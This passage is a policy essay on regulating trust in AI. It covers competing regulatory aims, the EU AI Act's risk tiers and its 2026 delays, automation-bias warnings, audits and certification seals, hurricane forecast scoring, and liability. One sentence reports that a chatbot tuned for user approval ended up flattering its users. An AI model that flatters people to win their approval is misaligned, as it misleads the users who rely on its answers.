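A company can adopt a rule to block any release that increases over-reliance, but it can also drop that rule when it becomes expensive. Lawmakers can make such rules binding, but they first have to decide what the rules are for. There are four competing aims, each with a good argument for it.

Governments often want wider use of AI. A screening tool that finds cancers helps nobody if clinics refuse to use it, and the people who miss out may already be worse off. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out that distrust may be concentrated among groups such as older people or communities that lost out from earlier technologies. If those groups avoid useful AI, inequality could grow.

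Lawmakers can try to make AI systems more trustworthy instead of trying to change what people do. This protects even people who trust every system they use. It is also more practical than trying to produce trust directly. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, observe that nobody can create trust on command, but contracts and audits backed by penalties can enforce trustworthiness.

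Even a very good system makes mistakes, so many researchers want users to have calibrated trust. A doctor who knows that a tool is weak on one type of tumour can still use it for the others.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, doubt that the public can judge for itself which AI systems to trust. Most people never choose the AI that scores their loan application or sorts their CV, and often they don't know it exists. Even if they did, they would lack the expertise to assess the growing number of such systems. Knowles and Richards therefore want trustworthy overseers whom the public can rely on without judging each system.

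| Aim | When trust exceeds reliability | When reliability exceeds trust |
|---|---|---|
| More uptake | Do nothing, unless failures start to put people off | Promote the system |
| More trustworthy systems | Improve the system or stop its use | Do nothing, because the system is already good |
| Calibrated trust in users | Show users where the system fails | Show users its record |
| Trustworthy overseers | Restrict the system and say so publicly | Test the system and vouch for it |

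Wider use of AI is a poor aim on its own, because it gives no reason to act against a popular system that doesn't work. It is reasonable to hope for once a system has proved reliable. Making systems better is worthwhile in any case, but it doesn't help people who refuse to use them. Helping users match their trust to a system's reliability addresses both the use of unreliable systems and the refusal of reliable ones, and so does making overseers trustworthy. The first approach suits professionals who use one tool every day and find out when it was wrong, but most other people will have to depend on overseers.

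### What would make overseers worth trusting?

Knowles and Richards start from how people trust professions. A patient lets a stranger in a white coat examine them without asking to see the stranger's exam results. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards explain such trust by three features of an institution:

- Signs that people understand, such as the white coat.
- Norms that people can see at work, because the institution punishes members who break them.
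- Power to enforce the norms, which is itself subject to checks.

They argue that AI has plenty of published principles but little of the rest. To supply the rest, they propose that developers document their systems in a standard form for trained auditors. The auditors' decisions would gradually form something like case law on which systems deserve trust, and regulators would announce when they had stopped a harmful system.

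Knowles and Richards also conjecture that explaining a system's inner workings to the public could erode trust, because it implies that people have to judge the system for themselves. Harper and Weber (2023) lean the opposite way in *Fiduciary Responsibility*. They draw on a sociological theory that the public accepts a risky technology if it brings a public benefit and the institutions running it seem competent and honest. Their main example is predictive policing in Los Angeles, and they argue that the police there failed to meet this standard. They conclude that institutions should let the public see much of how they turn data into decisions.

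The two positions can be combined. A resident of Los Angeles needs to know what the police use a crime-prediction model for, how often it has been wrong and who can stop its use, but may not need to know how it weighs its data.

Both accounts explain what makes overseers look trustworthy better than they explain how to ensure that overseers are trustworthy. A regulator that publicises two prosecutions a year may reassure people while hundreds of bad systems stay in use. Knowles and Richards reply that seeking to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. That is plausible only where outsiders can tell good work from bad. When OpenAI sought its users' approval, the result was a chatbot that flattered them. We can also apply Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust to overseers by asking whether public confidence would fall if the inspections stopped.

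### Does the EU confuse trustworthiness with acceptable risk?

The European Union's AI Act pursues uptake and trustworthiness together. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the text as it stood in July 2026. Under Article 1, the law's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust. The Act regulates systems on the expectation that trust will follow. In a 2020 policy paper, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI".

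The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit, must meet requirements such as documentation and human oversight. Most other systems face few duties.

Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the proposal, a high-risk system could go on sale once its remaining risks were "acceptable", a test that the final Act kept. They expect developers, who want to sell the system, to make most of these judgements. The test also treats trustworthiness as fixed when a product goes on sale, although it depends on continuing checks.

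They also doubt that trust will follow. Of 541 papers they found on trust and AI in the public sector, only nine were empirical studies of what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI, and none of those had participants from the EU. In one of the nine, US residents recognised that an algorithmic judge might be quicker and cheaper, but they trusted it less than a human one and were less willing to take a case to court. Adopting AI could therefore make people less willing to use an institution.

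The charge of conflation seems partly unfair. "Acceptable" in the Act is closer to what Taebi calls ethical acceptability and does not mean that the public accepts the risk, so the Act has not simply adopted the acceptance-based conception. Any usable standard of trustworthiness also needs a limit on error.

Laux and colleagues make a stronger argument when they ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer decides it is acceptable for its recruitment software to reject 5 percent of good applicants by mistake. The applicants bear most of the harm and have no say in the decision.

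Risk is also a poor guide to reliability. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* describes the Act as assigning its "proxies of trustworthiness" on the basis of risk. But a chatbot that often recommends films badly is still low-risk, because its mistakes do little harm. Someone who takes "low-risk" to mean "good" may then rely on the same chatbot for something important.

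Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

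The amendment also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still cover high-risk systems during the delay. But a job applicant who assumes the AI Act already guarantees human oversight of the software sorting their CV is placing too much trust in regulation.

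### Can a warning keep human overseers alert?

Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly named a cognitive bias. Like the other high-risk requirements, Article 14 will now not apply until the new dates.

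Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers every organisation that provides AI or uses it professionally. The 2026 amendment weakened it. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), organisations originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, but now have to "support the development" of it.

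*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act does not require standard training, a certificate, or any guarantee that an individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The regulator still advises organisations to record what they do, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed. Article 4 covers people who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, so it does not oblige anyone to teach Wilson how to judge medical advice from ChatGPT.

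Experiments suggest that knowing about the errors automated aids encourage protects people from them only weakly. When Skitka taught students about these errors, the students followed fewer wrong prompts but missed as many events that the aid failed to flag as before. Detroit detectives arrested Robert Williams even though the face match itself carried a written warning.

Laux and Ruschemeier give one reason why warnings have so little effect. Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, which depends on workload, tiredness and task difficulty as well as screen design. Article 14 places its duty on the provider, but the organisation using the system controls most of these causes. A provider can display a warning, but it can't give a caseworker with 200 files a day more time to read them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that organisations should share the duty, because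 Article 26 already requires them to give overseers the necessary training and support.

It would also be hard to prove that anyone had broken the rule. Suppose a benefits office's AI recommends refusing some valid claims. Caseworkers would refuse 20 percent of these claims if they worked alone, but 50 percent after seeing the recommendation. If the claims they would refuse alone are also refused with the AI, then the AI caused three in five of the wrong refusals. Yet no claimant could show that the AI caused their own refusal. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check, for instance, how many seconds overseers spent on each case.

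People will sometimes also disagree about whether the output was wrong. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a recruitment system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's minimum of 80 percent. Inviting one more woman would close the gap, so an overseer who lets the result stand may have judged it fair rather than failed to check it.

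Article 14 may not apply to some systems. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk if, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias could give such a system more influence than its provider intended. Under EU data protection law, a system's actual influence matters. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies decisively on it, even when a person formally makes the decision.

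Warning overseers about automation bias can also do harm if it leads them to reject correct output. The Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so providers have a reason to make overseers reject the AI's output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred occasional human error to a shift of power towards machines. That preference is easier to defend in the courts than in medicine. In Berger and colleagues' pooled experiments, people already lost many more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

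Testing overseers would be more useful than warning them. An organisation could slip cases with known answers into their ordinary work, some with correct AI output and some with incorrect output, and remove these cases before anyone acted on the decisions. If overseers approved 60 of 100 planted errors, the organisation could not present the overseers as an effective safeguard, however much training they had completed. If they also rejected many correct outputs, more warnings would make things worse.

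Laux and Ruschemeier mention such testing as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. They suggest that official technical standards should instead refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist. Lawmakers could still require tests for uses where a missed error does the most damage.

### What evidence should developers have to provide?

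Manzini and colleagues ask when people would be justified in trusting an AI assistant that acts for them. Such a person has to trust both the assistant and its developer, and each needs to be competent and to share the user's interests. An assistant might be excellent at finding holidays, for example, but favour airlines and hotels that have paid its developer. Better accuracy would not fix that. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence at three levels, each of which can be applied to the holiday assistant:

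- **Design.** Developers test the assistant before and after release, including how people use it. A trial could show whether users notice that an option is sponsored.
- **Organisational practices.** Developers publish commitments, set up internal review and document their systems in claims precise enough to be proved false. "Payments do not affect the order of results" is such a claim.
- **Third-party governance.** Regulators and outside auditors check what developers tell them. They could compare the assistant's recommendations with its payment records.

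No level is sufficient by itself. Developers cannot foresee every way people will use an assistant, and their internal practices come under commercial pressure. Outsiders can resist that pressure, but they may struggle to work out who is responsible when one company builds the underlying model and another builds the assistant. Manzini and colleagues think developers' own practices may not be enough, and this view is more persuasive because they all worked at Google when they wrote it.

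The United States has relied partly on voluntary commitments rather than law. Its government secured them from leading AI companies in 2023. Manzini and colleagues count publishing such commitments as one way for developers to show that they deserve trust. But they also cite the worry that a company improves its reputation as soon as it signs, yet often faces few consequences for breaking a commitment.

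Outside audits should be better evidence than a company's own word, but less so if the company hires the auditor. Laux and colleagues see this danger in the EU's proposal, which seemed to let developers choose and pay the outside body that assesses them. An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and charging the companies for the work.

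An audit of internal controls can show that a company follows its safety procedures, but not how often its chatbot gets a drug dose right.

### Can a seal of approval create over-trust?

A company that passes an audit will want to advertise it. Knowles and Richards welcome this if the certificate represents a genuine audit, but think that many self-issued certificates would damage trust. A seal can save people a lot of work, but it can also make them trust a system too much if they think the seal is harder to get than it is.

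Suppose that 80 of every 100 systems on the market are good. A strict auditor passes all the good ones and two of the 20 bad ones, so a system with its seal has a 98 percent chance of being good. A lenient auditor passes all the good ones and 18 of the bad ones, so its seal raises the chance only from 80 to 82 percent. If the two seals look equally official, people will probably trust them equally.

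In the EU, high-risk AI systems will carry the CE mark, which buyers know from toys and kettles and may mistake for official approval. The AI Act defines it as a marking "by which a provider indicates" that the system meets the requirements. Under the proposal that Laux and colleagues analysed, many providers could do the checking themselves. The mark's reliability therefore depends on how well the companies that use it are supervised.

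Even an accurate certification seal can leave people worse off if it leads them to check so much less that more errors get through. The same can happen when a system improves.

It is unclear how often seals have this effect in practice. Laux and colleagues describe a related experiment by Aoki on nursing care in Japan. More people preferred a care plan made with AI's help when they were assured that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human had little or no effect on the outcome.

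A certification seal for an AI system would do less harm if it stated the task and version tested, gave the error rate for each group of users, and expired after a fixed time. Auditors should also publish a list of systems that have lost their seal. If no system ever loses its seal, the public has little reason to think the seal depends on quality.

### Why do hurricane forecasters accept AI?

Some institutions have stronger evidence of an AI system's reliability than any certification seal provides. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center partnered with Google DeepMind, which had built an AI model that predicts the paths and strength of tropical storms.

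The Center's forecasters can base their acceptance of such a model on scores. The Center predicts the position of each storm up to five days ahead, and later publishes how far its own forecasts and those of the main models missed. It also compares these errors with those of a simple baseline, which relies on the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms:

skill = (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

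If the baseline misses by 200 miles and a model misses by 80, the model's skill is 60 percent. Comparing the model with the baseline keeps it from scoring well merely because the year's storms were easy to predict.

The scores can also show that forecasters rely too little on a model. If a model predicted storms' paths better than the Center's official forecasts year after year, the forecasters might do better by following it more closely. But a single season contains few storms, and forecasters also try to avoid sudden changes that could confuse people deciding whether to evacuate.

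Several of the conditions that make this possible are rare elsewhere:

- Everyone can soon see where the storm went. An employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done.
- The forecast does not change the storm. If AI predicts that a patient will deteriorate and doctors then prevent it, the prediction looks wrong.
- The same question comes up again and again, and forecasters record their answers in advance. Chatbot users ask all sorts of questions, and nobody scores most of the answers.
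- A public agency with no model to sell keeps the score.

Residents of Florida do not have to form an opinion of DeepMind's model, because they can listen to the Center. Knowles and Richards recommend this kind of oversight, and it works here because the Center's own forecasts are scored too. The case therefore shows how experts can come to accept AI on good grounds, but not how the public would respond if people had to interpret the scores themselves.

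Predictions in some other uses of AI can be checked almost as well. A biopsy can settle whether AI was right about a mole, and an electricity company soon learns whether AI predicted demand correctly. Regulators could ask for published accuracy scores in such cases. Where a prediction changes the outcome, they would need randomised trials, like the Swedish one on breast screening.

### Which policies suit which mistake?

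When people trust a system too much, lawmakers can limit its marketing, require incident reports, make someone liable for the harm it causes, or take it off the market.

Limits on marketing can work before anyone is hurt, and California's ruling against Tesla shows that regulators will enforce them. Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" includes the uses its provider claims for it in promotional material, so a company that advertises a general chatbot as a way to screen job applicants could bring it under the high-risk rules. But people also over-trust chatbots because they write fluently, and limits on marketing cannot prevent that.

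Incident reports reveal failures that nobody foresaw. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. It leaves out near misses, which could give earlier warning. Reports would also be more useful if companies had to state how many times people used the system, so that regulators could calculate an incident rate.

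Liability gives a company a reason to reduce both errors and over-reliance. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 1 percent of them are wrong, and users follow half of the wrong ones, losing €200 each time. The total harm is €1 million. The company could cut that in half by halving the number of errors, or by helping users spot three in four errors instead of one in two.

Liability has this effect only if people discover the harm and can prove its cause. If one victim in ten does both, halving the harm saves the company €50,000 rather than €500,000. A company is also rarely liable for harm that people suffer because they didn't use its product, so it may protect itself with warnings that scare off people the product would have helped.

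Taking a system off the market is the most drastic response. Under the Act, withdrawal stops further supply but leaves existing users relying on a faulty system. Recall can disable systems already in use, but it also takes them away from people they serve well. A narrower ban can avoid some of this harm, as when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets.

When people trust a good system too little, open data and independent testing are more suitable. Open data lets critics do their own calculations, including for groups whose results are hidden by an average. Publishing data does not always raise trust. Laux and colleagues cite O'Neill's example of the UK's annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, which were meant to build trust but seem to have increased mistrust of scientists. The reports may still have been useful if readers learned something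 true that worried them. A government that publishes data should therefore check whether trust has moved closer to what the evidence supports, not whether it has risen.

Independent testing helps people who can't analyse data themselves, provided they trust the tester. Laux and colleagues note that groups that have suffered discrimination may reasonably doubt credentials that others accept. They also describe a US survey in which people trusted university researchers more than technology companies to develop and manage AI in the public interest. A hospital whose patients doubt a tool could let a patients' group choose who tests it. Patients who object to the tool for reasons other than reliability would still not be obliged to accept it if it tested well.

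Measures against over-trust can cause under-trust. When a regulator recalls one faulty diagnostic tool, patients may start refusing similar tools that work. Publishing test results for the similar tools on the same day would give patients a reason to keep using those that work.
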